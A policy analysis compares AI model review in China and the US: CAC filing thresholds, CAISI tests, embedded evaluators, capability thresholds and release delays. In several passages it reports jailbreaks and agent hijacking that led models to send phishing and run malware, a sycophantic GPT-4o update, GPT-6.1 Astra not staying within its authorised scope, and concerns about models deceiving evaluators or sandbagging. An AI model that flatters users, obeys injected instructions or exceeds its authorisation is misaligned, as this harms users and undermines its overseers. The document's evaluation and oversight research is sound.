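The CAC does not publish how many questions its officials ask, how many people do this work or how often they reject the provider's results. The available evidence suggests that the provider does most of the testing and officials check a sample, but it is not enough to estimate what percentage each does.

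A test account lets officials use the chatbot roughly as users will see it, with its filters on. This suits a review of what the service says to the public, but it is a poor way to measure what the underlying model could do without its safeguards. CAISI often gets a special version for that purpose.

The CAC enforces the government's political rules and has no separate duty to assess models impartially, although it does not depend on chatbot companies for its income. It holds providers accountable for their tests. It also runs its own tests, for which the public cannot hold it accountable. Some local governments want AI companies to succeed, and Shenzhen has paid companies for registering algorithms.

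### Placing evaluators inside the companies

External evaluators who arrive just before release see only the end of a model's development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the company with an employee's level of access, so that they could watch training and internal use, and examine the company's procedures as well as its models.

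Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR inside access. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, six METR employees have desks at the company, use its equipment and have roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff. They cannot see customer data, privileged legal conversations or, as a rule, the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can remove passages in narrow categories fixed beforehand. METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts go too far.

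OpenAI has been more restrictive. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. Their assignments differ:

- Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, examining whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the company's controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
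- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, and plans a second assessment of the company's monitors.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them.

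In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access", but Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says the programme falls short. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell the company before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors may ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

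Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms and agrees that they break Altman's promise, though he considers all four organisations good choices. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how any redaction or refusal limits its conclusions.

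A dispute over dismissals has made these restrictions look worse. In the autumn OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

Some critics object to embedding evaluators in companies at all. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor at Newcastle University, thinks evaluators who share an office and a social life with a company's staff will come to see things its way. Chiodo shares this worry but says auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents can be as useless as none. An evaluator who keeps away from the staff avoids their influence but loses much of the information that makes embedding worthwhile. Short assignments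 and a change of team would probably be a better safeguard than isolation.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the state and a bank cannot tell them to leave, whereas METR and Apollo are present only by invitation. The SAFE AI Act would come closer to the banking model by embedding government evaluators with legal powers.

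### Can private evaluators replace the state?

Gottheimer says private evaluators lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. He is right that they currently lack the clearances some tests require. A tester may need to compare a chatbot's advice with classified research to judge whether the advice would help someone build a weapon. But a government can clear private experts, as the United States does for defence contractors.

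His point about capacity applies to both private and government evaluators. METR, Apollo and Transluce are small, but so is CAISI, and Congress would have to spend much more before CAISI or a new NSA office could review every frontier model in depth. Private evaluators have also gained access beyond finished models, such as through METR's planned work on OpenAI's training run.

Private testers cannot easily replace the state's legal authority. The Associated Press notes that developers can limit private evaluators' access or not use them at all. A law could give private testers a right of access, but the state would still have to enforce it and decide what happens after a bad result. Private specialists should probably do much of the testing, with security-cleared officials running the tests that involve weapons and advanced hacking, and a public authority guaranteeing access for both.

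A controlled trial would give better evidence of how the testers compare in skill. Researchers could plant known faults in several models and give them to a developer's team, a private evaluator, CAISI, UK AISI and the NSA, with the same time and computing power. They would count the faults each team found and the false alarms it raised. UK AISI has already run a smaller exercise of this kind, comparing ten methods of detecting models that deliberately underperform in tests. Repeating the trial with and without classified information would show how much security clearances matter.

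A similar trial could test the value of embedding by giving one team an employee's access and another only the finished model. It could not measure independence, because the testers would know that no real product was at stake. The best evidence about independence will be the reports from the current pilots, including whether they contain findings that embarrass the company, how much the company redacts, how often it refuses to confirm what its employees said, and whether it changes a model or postpones a release as a result. If Apollo's four months began with the announcement, its work at OpenAI will end in March 2027.

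## What a model has to pass

China's national standard sets percentage thresholds, including the share of a model's answers that must be acceptable. American developers describe dangerous abilities in words and judge whether a new model has them. The US government's own threshold is classified and covers only hacking.

### The Chinese standard

China's standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, so it does not bind companies by itself. But it is partly meant to support filing, and a provider that departed from it would have to satisfy the CAC in some other way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the final text into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The translators doubt that China can enforce the stricter parts while its AI companies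 compete fiercely and release new versions quickly.

The drafters came from universities, government laboratories, a police ministry research institute, and companies that have to comply, including Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek. DeepSeek therefore helped write the test for its own chatbot, much as OpenAI writes its own safety framework, but the Chinese government issued the final text.

Most of the numbers come from an earlier technical document, TC260-003, which the national cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) is a translation of it. With small differences in wording, both documents list the same 31 risks:

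- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image, promotion of terrorism, pornography, and false and harmful information;
- nine kinds of discrimination, including by ethnicity, belief, gender, age and health;
- five commercial violations, such as infringing copyright or revealing trade secrets;
- seven violations of other people's rights, including their privacy, their reputation and their physical or mental health;
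- two failings in sensitive services such as medical advice and psychological counselling, where an answer may be badly wrong or simply no help.

Checks begin with the training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website or a published dataset, the provider examines a random sample. If more than 5% of the content falls under the first 29 risks, the provider may not use the source. It repeats the check after collection and then filters everything it will train on.

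To test the filtering, assessors manually check at least 4,000 items of each type of data (text, images, audio and video), and at least 96% must be clean. Software also checks at least a tenth of the data of each type, and at least 98% of that must be clean. These limits are loose for a large model, since a provider with a billion training documents could meet the 98% rate with 20 million bad ones.

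For the finished model, the provider builds three banks of questions and a list of keywords.

| What the provider builds | Minimum size | Minimum sample for the test | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords for filtering | 10,000, updated weekly | None | None |
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000, updated monthly | 1,000 answers marked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable in each sample |
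| Questions the model should refuse | 500, updated monthly | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500, updated monthly | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks. The question banks must cover every language the service supports and every kind of output it produces, so a chatbot that also makes pictures needs questions that test its pictures.

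The last row of the table limits refusals. Without it, a provider could do well by making its chatbot refuse anything sensitive. The questions the model should answer deal with China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. The requirement does little to limit censorship, because a chatbot can pass by reciting the official account of an event.

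Only the 90% rate appears in the main body of the Chinese text, where section 5.2 requires providers to meet it. The sizes of the banks, the samples and the refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference". CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024), a translation of the May 2024 draft, has the 90% rate in the appendix too, so the drafters later gave it more weight. TC260-003 put all the pass rates in its main text and called for three samples of answers instead of two, because it treated keyword checks and classifier checks separately.

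The provider, or a contractor it hires, marks the answers first. Under TC260-003, the provider could report that it had failed an item, explain why and submit a plan for meeting the requirement later. The report would then conclude that the service partly met the requirements. The 2025 appendix allows only two results for each item, compliant and non-compliant. Neither document requires the CAC to reject a service that scores 89%, so officials judge results near the pass mark.

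### What a 90% pass rate allows

Suppose people mark 1,000 answers from a new chatbot. The model can give 100 unacceptable ones and pass.

The rule counts every unacceptable answer equally, so a model can pass even if all its failures concern the same few subjects. A provider needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums account for 1,130 questions in a bank of 2,000, and the provider can choose the subjects of the other 870. If the bank includes only 20 questions on harm to people's health, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten of them, and a model that gets them all wrong will lose about one percentage point.

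Chance can also decide the result for a model near the pass limit. A model whose true rate of unacceptable answers is 11% has about a one-in-six chance of passing a sample of 1,000. The second sample makes a lucky pass less likely, but the standard does not limit how many times a provider may run the test before filing.

The rule is stricter than the 90% rate suggests, however. The questions concentrate on the listed risks, so ordinary users should see a much lower rate of bad answers. The 90% rate also applies to the model's output before any filter changes it. If the service's filters catch 90 of the 100 bad answers, only ten would reach a user or an official with a test account.

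A percentage is a sensible measure for faults like stereotypes, insults and false claims about living people. These faults are common enough that 1,000 answers give a fair estimate of how often they occur. Each one usually does limited damage, and halving the rate roughly halves the harm. Users also notice many of them and can complain, which gives the provider a chance to correct the model.

Help with a biological weapon is different because one usable answer may be enough. If a model gives usable help once in every 10,000 answers to questions about such weapons, the test would have roughly a 90% chance of finding no dangerous answer, even if all 1,000 questions in the sample were about them. If one did appear, it would count as one of the 100 failures that the rule permits.

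An attacker can rephrase a question as often as he likes and keep the best reply. If each attempt independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, he would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 tries, and a simple program could send them all for him. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure should do better.

Testers need to know whether a model could give a dangerous answer at all and how much effort it takes to get past its safeguards, and a 90% pass rate on a bank of questions measures neither.

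### Capability thresholds

Developers' safety frameworks start with what a model can do. The table gives three companies' thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind's entry is based on the September 2025 version of its framework.

| Threshold | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Give a novice with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
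| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process of making one without people |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make and use a known kind of weapon that could cause a catastrophe |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Significantly help a capable group, such as a moderately funded team with expert support, to make and use a new weapon that could do far more damage than Covid-19 |
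| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift 1 | Give people with low to medium resources enough help to cause severe additional harm |

The lower thresholds concern people who could not make a weapon alone, while the higher ones at OpenAI and Anthropic concern weapons that nobody has made before. Either company could therefore consider a model safe enough to give to students but still worry about a state laboratory using it.

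OpenAI rates a model High for hacking if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that would be useful in real operations. GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level, which concerns well-defended systems. Google DeepMind asks whether a model helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause severe additional harm.

None of these definitions contains a pass mark. The terms "meaningful", "significantly" and "enough" require judgement, so the companies weigh several kinds of evidence, such as expert questions, trials with volunteers and attacks on simulated networks. They also ask specialists to test how far they can get in a dangerous project with the model's help.

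Some of these tests have numerical warning levels, such as 80% on OpenAI's biological-threat questions. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels so that it can study a model more closely before the model reaches a critical level. If a model scores above a warning level, the company can still conclude from the rest of the evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability.

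The company's own leaders decide borderline cases. They have sometimes been cautious, as OpenAI was with Astra. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached an earlier version of its lower weapons threshold. Nothing requires either company to be as cautious in the next borderline case.

A developer can still release a model that reaches a threshold, as long as the model and its safeguards pass together. The standard for passing is even vaguer than the definition of the ability. Under the Chinese standard, an outsider with the same questions and answers could at least repeat the calculation.

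The American government's threshold for a covered frontier model is even harder to assess because it is classified. The public cannot know whether the NSA uses a fixed score or weighs several tests, or how it treats a model just below the threshold.

### Harms that capability tests miss

A chatbot can stay below every capability threshold and still harm the people who use it. OpenAI's framework has no threshold for bad medical advice, discrimination, invented accusations or emotional dependence. OpenAI tests for several of these separately and publishes some results, but a poor score does not trigger the framework's rule against release.

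In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas, then withdrew it within days. The update had done well in OpenAI's usual tests, though some expert testers had thought its behaviour seemed slightly off. OpenAI later admitted that its pre-release checks included no specific test for flattery, and tests of weapons or hacking would not have found the problem.

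In a more serious case that August, the parents of a 16-year-old boy in California sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and discussed methods with him over several months. Whatever a court decides about responsibility, a model far weaker than Astra could cause the alleged harm, because it requires no rare scientific ability.

Google DeepMind has added a threshold for harmful manipulation, while OpenAI in 2025 dropped persuasion from the abilities it tracks and left it to other policies. Both companies still seem concerned mainly with large-scale effects.

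The Chinese standard is better here because its 31 risks include several of the harms that the frameworks omit. Providers that serve children must let guardians limit the children's use and may not sell them services unsuited to their legal capacity. Users must be able to stop a provider from training on their conversations, and if the option is in a menu, it must be within four clicks of the main screen.

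The minimum question bank contains only 20 questions on harm to physical or mental health, and a list of test questions is a poor way to detect user dependence that grows over weeks of conversation. China's separate assessment for companion services, introduced in July 2026, addresses this risk more directly.

### Chinese models tested abroad

The United States has produced some evidence of how well models from regulated Chinese companies resist misuse. On 30 September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models, R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists the American models as OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it built with universities and other agencies.

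In CAISI's tests, the DeepSeek models had much weaker safeguards than the American models. When CAISI sent openly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested the models as agents, using malicious instructions to try to divert them from their task. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to obey those instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

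CAISI also measured how often models repeated what it called inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, and found four times as many in DeepSeek's answers as in the American models'. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* gives figures for one dataset, in which V3.1 repeated such claims in 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. An answer that worsened DeepSeek's result in this test might well have helped it meet the Chinese standard.

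CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights on its own computers, according to TechRepublic, so it did not test the filters on DeepSeek's public chatbot. The weights of GPT-5 and Opus 4 are not public, so CAISI must have relied on their developers for access, and some protections may have been active. The 94% and 8% rates may therefore exaggerate the difference between the two countries' finished services. But they fairly reflect the risk for anyone who uses DeepSeek's downloaded weights, which come without the filters.

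The tester also had an interest in the result. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department and had instructions under President Trump's AI Action Plan to evaluate Chinese frontier models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the study as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and claimed it showed American dominance. CAISI chose the benchmarks, which included a test for Chinese propaganda but no reported test for American political bias. But DeepSeek's weights are public, so independent researchers could repeat much of the work and expose any errors.

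In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though behind the leading American ones (CAISI, 2025). It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). These comparisons of general ability matter for safety only indirectly, by suggesting how soon Chinese models might gain dangerous skills that American models already have.

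CAISI's report on the safeguards of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was mixed. The model helped develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models did. But CAISI also found that it might resist hijacking and jailbreaking better than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. Its decision to publish that finding suggests that CAISI wasn't only trying to discredit Chinese AI.

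UK AISI joined CAISI for a test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. They used ExploitBench, with 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 software, and a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports these results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on ExploitBench | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
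| Flaws on which the model gained full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average steps completed in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3 finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access. That probably falls short of OpenAI's High level, which concerns reasonably hardened targets, but a reviewer who gave the single complete attack more weight might disagree.

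K3's safeguards did not block any of this work. The institutes had switched off the system-level safeguards of the closed American models to measure their full ability, so the scores can't be used to compare the safety of the public versions. The simulated network had no active defenders. CAISI warns that its overall cyber estimate for K3 is less certain than for other models because it is based only on ExploitBench.

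A smaller test by researchers at the China Media Project did include the filters. They tried to jailbreak chatbots with a trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max gave accurate instructions for making explosives, poisons and a biological agent. The researchers also tried DeepSeek's own website, where its extra risk controls were presumably running, and were not reassured. They published no count of attempts or failures, so their work doesn't show how common the weakness was.

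These findings don't mean the companies cheated in their filings. The standard requires providers to monitor for malicious inputs, including injection and other adversarial attacks, but in the suggested check an assessor only looks for monitoring rules, a detection plan and logs. No required score covers resistance to jailbreaks, so a chatbot could meet every required score and still be vulnerable to a well-known one.

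### Weapons, hacking and loss of control in Chinese rules

Section 4 of TC260-003 told providers to pay close attention to catastrophic risks: AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and the use of generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It set no test, threshold or pass rate for any of them.

The drafters had removed that passage by May 2024, and the final standard does not restore it. The 31 risks include promotion of terrorism and a general category for other content that Chinese law prohibits. An assessor could mark bomb-making instructions as unacceptable under one of these, but would be judging only the model's answer. The standard includes no test of what a model could do with its refusals removed, or of whether it would deceive its developer or escape control.

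A new version of the AI Safety Governance Framework describes these dangers in more detail. The standards committee published it under the CAC's supervision on 14 September 2026, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). The framework warns that models may gain permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive their evaluators, hide their abilities and bypass safeguards, and it says AI must remain under human control. It also discusses agents that can run programs and handle files. If these are poorly monitored, a mistake could become a real action outside the intended limits.

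But the framework ties no mandatory duties to a model's capability, according to the American research firm SemiAnalysis, whose findings appear in The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The firm concluded that China's binding rules deal mainly with applications and their effects on users. A Chinese developer whose model became very good at hacking would thus have no published level at which it had to add safeguards or stop.

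Developers may run such tests without being told to. DeepSeek says in a public document that it evaluates its models for safety, attacks them to find weaknesses and manages risks internally. Outsiders can rarely check claims like this. SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021 and found published safety results for 31 of them. Only nine of those models had results available by launch. The firm counted only specific findings about a named model, which excluded general statements like DeepSeek's. It stressed that models without published results may still have been tested.

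SemiAnalysis gave no comparable percentage for American developers, who also leave many smaller releases without detailed reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for major launches, but SemiAnalysis found no major Chinese developer that had released a frontier text model with published tests of hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. Much of the public evidence on Kimi K3's hacking ability therefore comes from British and American government testers, who could examine the model because Moonshot had released its weights.

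## How long each kind of review delays a release

Even a chatbot that meets every requirement can be released months late because its developer must first show that it does. The delay consists of the time spent testing and the time spent fixing any problems found. Published figures rarely separate the two.

### Ernie Bot's 24 weeks

Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023 and at first admitted only invited users. It opened the service to everyone 168 days later, on 31 August, after the government had cleared Baidu and two start-ups, Baichuan and Zhipu AI, according to TRT World's *China's Baidu rolls out its ChatGPT rival ERNIE Bot to public*.

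For most of that time, China had no final rules for Baidu to satisfy. The Interim Measures took effect on 15 August, 16 days before Ernie Bot opened to the public. Eight companies and institutions launched their services at about the same time, according to Asian Legal Business. The review probably took longer than 16 days, since the CAC was already demanding long assessment reports from developers that summer. But much of Ernie Bot's delay came from the wait for the new rules, which later applicants did not face.

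Investors seem to have expected a worse outcome. A Jefferies analyst called the approval "a positive surprise" in The Star's *Baidu, SenseTime among first firms to win China AI approval* (2023), and Baidu's shares rose by as much as 4.8%.

The wait deprived Baidu of information about how people used its product. Its chief executive, Robin Li, said the public opening would bring in "massive" feedback to improve the chatbot, according to DW. Baidu also lost most of its head start, as Baichuan, which was founded after Baidu unveiled Ernie Bot, won approval in the same group. Fortune (2025) describes Baidu as an early mover that soon faced fierce competition. But strong rivals would probably have appeared even without any review.

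### Filing times since 2024

The CAC publishes no processing times, so the evidence comes from local officials, companies that sell help with filings, and one applicant.

According to NBC Chicago, an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times anonymously in 2024 that the company's model failed its first round of tests for unclear reasons and passed the second only after months of "guessing and adjusting". Fixing the model took longer than testing it, partly because nobody had told the company what was wrong.

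Beijing officials gave a more favourable picture at a press conference on 28 February 2026. They said one-on-one guidance had cut the average filing time from four months to two, according to a news flash, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Beijing's average matters because the city had about 30% of the country's filings in January, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026). But the officials were advertising their own service, and the news flash does not define the start of the filing period. If the average covers only successful filings, it also omits companies that gave up.

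Foreign companies may need extra time for a preliminary consultation before they can submit anything. Tech Jack Solutions, a consultancy that sells advice on filing, estimates that this takes one to three months. If officials did not include the consultation in Beijing's old and new averages, the total would be three to seven months.

| Procedure | Reported time | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
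| Model filing, 2024 | Months of changes after a failed first round | Employee of an applicant |
| Model filing in Beijing, before the guidance scheme | Four months on average | City officials |
| Model filing in Beijing, February 2026 | Two months on average | City officials |
| Model filing, August 2026 | "Several months", with no guaranteed limit | Sabio, for a filing-service company |
| Consultation before a foreign company files | One to three months | Tech Jack Solutions, a consultancy |
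| Algorithm filing | Up to 40 working days | AppInChina, a filing-service company |

The last figure comes from AppInChina's *What is China’s AI Algorithm Filing?*. That filing need not lengthen the wait, because a company can prepare both filings at once. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes algorithm filing as largely a formality, whereas in model filing the authorities test the model directly over several rounds. Registering an app built on a filed model should be even quicker. Pi and colleagues describe it as mainly record-keeping, without substantive approval beforehand.

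The CAC has been accepting services faster. It accepted 48 in January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), and 133 in September and October. This suggests officials have more capacity than before, although the Spring Festival holiday may have lowered the first figure.

Multiplying the number of services accepted per day by the average wait in days gives a rough estimate of how many are waiting at once. The CAC accepted 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, or about 1.6 a day. If Beijing's two-month average held nationwide, roughly 100 services that were later accepted were waiting on a typical day. With a four-month average, the number would be about 200.

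### Apple's wait

On 2 December 2026, ordinary users in mainland China were still waiting for Apple Intelligence, the AI features Apple introduced in other countries in October 2024. Apple had confirmed that it would release them to the public that month as part of iOS 27.3, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026).

Apple still had to wait after the CAC registered the service in July. MacRumors predicted a launch within a few months in *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China* (2026). But Apple also needed network access permits from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology before it could add Alibaba's models to iPhones, according to *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026). Developers received a test version on 4 November, according to TechNode's *Apple Intelligence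 enters developer beta in China with Qwen integration* (2026). By 2 December, 140 days had passed since the July announcement. The first release will lack the new Siri AI and the image generator Image Playground.

Commercial problems caused part of the two-year delay that news reports attribute to regulation. Apple needed Chinese partners because China restricts foreign AI, and in February 2025 Fortune relayed a report that Baidu was struggling to meet Apple's standards. A version of the product was working by March 2026, when Apple briefly switched the features on for some Chinese users by mistake. The four months between then and the CAC's acceptance are therefore better evidence of regulatory delay than the full two years.

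Other foreign companies have finished sooner. Mercedes-Benz passed the national filing in November 2025 with a car assistant that uses a model from Douyin, a ByteDance company. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) describes this as the city's first approval of a model from a foreign company.

### How the American window shrank from 90 days to 30

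President Trump was due to sign an executive order on frontier models on 21 May 2026. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a covered model before the developer passed it to trusted partners. Some in the industry wanted 14 days. Trump rejected the draft hours before the signing ceremony, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. On 2 June he signed a version with a 30-day limit. This account comes from a client note by BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm.

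Trump's officials have not explained publicly why they chose 30 days. The number looks like a compromise between the draft and the industry's request rather than an estimate of how long a competent test takes. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the shorter window a minor win for the industry because the rest of the order was "substantially the same". Companies also feared, with some reason, that the voluntary system would later become compulsory. An early unsigned draft would have made vetting mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

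In an early indication of how the arrangement would work, OpenAI made GPT-5.6 available only to a restricted group of users for about two weeks before 9 July. Officials did not finish the framework until August, so the restriction followed no settled procedure. De Mooy points out that the episode left undefined when the review period starts, what justifies an extension, and what happens when time runs out. The delay was close to the 14 days that some companies had wanted, but a 30-day limit offers little certainty if officials can choose when it starts.

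She proposes that every review end in release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a time-limited delay to gather more evidence, or a restriction under a named legal power. A developer could then plan around the longest likely wait.

### How long developers test

Developers do not publish a standard testing period either. OpenAI said in March 2023 it had spent six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before release. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the main safety tests for GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date. OpenAI admitted the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers were getting only days with new models, and that people familiar with the work blamed competition. METR had about three weeks to test OpenAI's o3 that spring.

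OpenAI explained that it had automated much of the work. This is plausible for some tests. For example, the automated red-teaming of GPT-6 Astra used 200,000 chip-hours, which would take a little over eight days on 1,000 chips. But more chips do not speed up a trial with volunteers or an expert's search for an unfamiliar danger. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into the work.

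OpenAI released Astra, one of the newest models, 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, and before UK AISI had finished its tests. These cases make it likely that launch dates have limited testing, at least at OpenAI. They do not establish that testing time has steadily declined across the industry, because the reported periods cover different things. The six months of work on GPT-4 included training it to behave better, while METR's three weeks were only the time that one outside group had access.

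### Models that developers held back

Companies have also delayed their own releases for longer than any window in the American order. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its early text generator GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse. Anthropic had trained its first Claude model by the summer of 2022 but did not release it until March 2023. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model for further safety tests and released it about three weeks later.

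In September 2026, despite intense competition, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to a model it had launched less than four weeks earlier. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

A deadline for government testers would have limited only part of such a delay. Officials might have found the fault within 30 days, but OpenAI would still have needed time to correct it, as the Hangzhou company did. A law that automatically clears a model for release at the deadline protects developers from slow officials. But unless officials can also act on what they find, it would clear a faulty model on the same date as a sound one.

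### What 30 or 60 days would cost

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that a leading model keeps its lead for a median of about seven weeks. Open-weight models trail the frontier by roughly four months. The table compares several review periods with these figures, converted to 49 and 120 days.

| Length of review | Share of a median lead | Share of the open-weight lag |
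|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as some companies wanted | 29% | 12% |
| 30 days, as in the signed order | 61% | 25% |
| 60 days | 122% | 50% |
| 90 days, as in the May draft | 184% | 75% |

Suppose one developer finishes a leading model and a rival finishes a better one 49 days later. If the first developer waits 30 days for a review and the rival releases its model immediately, the first model leads the market for 19 days. If the review takes 60 days, the first model comes out 11 days after the better one.

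If the law makes both developers wait, their release dates move back by the same amount and the first developer keeps its 49-day lead. Customers still get each model 30 or 60 days later, but the delay doesn't have to grow from one model to the next.

An American review would not delay open weights published by a Chinese company, so a review of 30 or 60 days could shrink the lag that the public sees between American and Chinese models from 120 days to 90 or 60. The effect would be proportionally smaller for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose lag CAISI estimates at eight months, because 60 days is a quarter of that.

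A median also doesn't show how short some leads are. If a rival were equally likely to take the lead on any given day, about 35% of leads would last less than 30 days and 57% less than 60 days. Real releases come in clusters, so these percentages are only an illustration.

The calculation probably overstates the delay because it assumes that nothing else happens during the review. Government testers can start on an unfinished model while the developer runs its own tests. If they need 30 days and start 21 days before the developer is ready, the review adds nine days. The developer may then have to repeat some tests, since further training can change the model. Under the American order, the review might not delay the public launch, because the 30 days end with the release to trusted partners.

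Epoch's figure also measures ability, not sales. A company with loyal customers may lose little by releasing second, and it can use the new model internally while it waits. Customers, however, go without the model's benefits during those weeks. Catching a fault before release might be worth far more to them than those benefits, but they gain nothing from the delay if the review finds no fault.

Unpredictable delays also make a release harder to plan. A company can book advertising and computing power around a fixed 60-day wait more easily than around a filing in China, which might take two months or six.

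### Has review slowed Chinese AI?

China's filing requirement has clearly delayed some products. It is harder to prove that the requirement has made Chinese models less capable, because chip shortages could have the same effect. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the embargo was a bigger problem for his company than a lack of money.

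A shortage of chips makes it harder to train a strong model, while a filing delay lengthens the time between finishing a model and opening a service. Developers can apparently publish weights without filing, so waiting for the CAC is unlikely to explain most of DeepSeek's eight-month gap in ability.

Filing could still have slowed development indirectly. Baidu went without feedback from the general public for months, and engineers who compile keyword lists and test questions have less time to improve the model. Companies may also avoid training data that would be hard to defend in a filing. Filing probably slows small firms most, since the same paperwork takes up a larger share of their staff's time.

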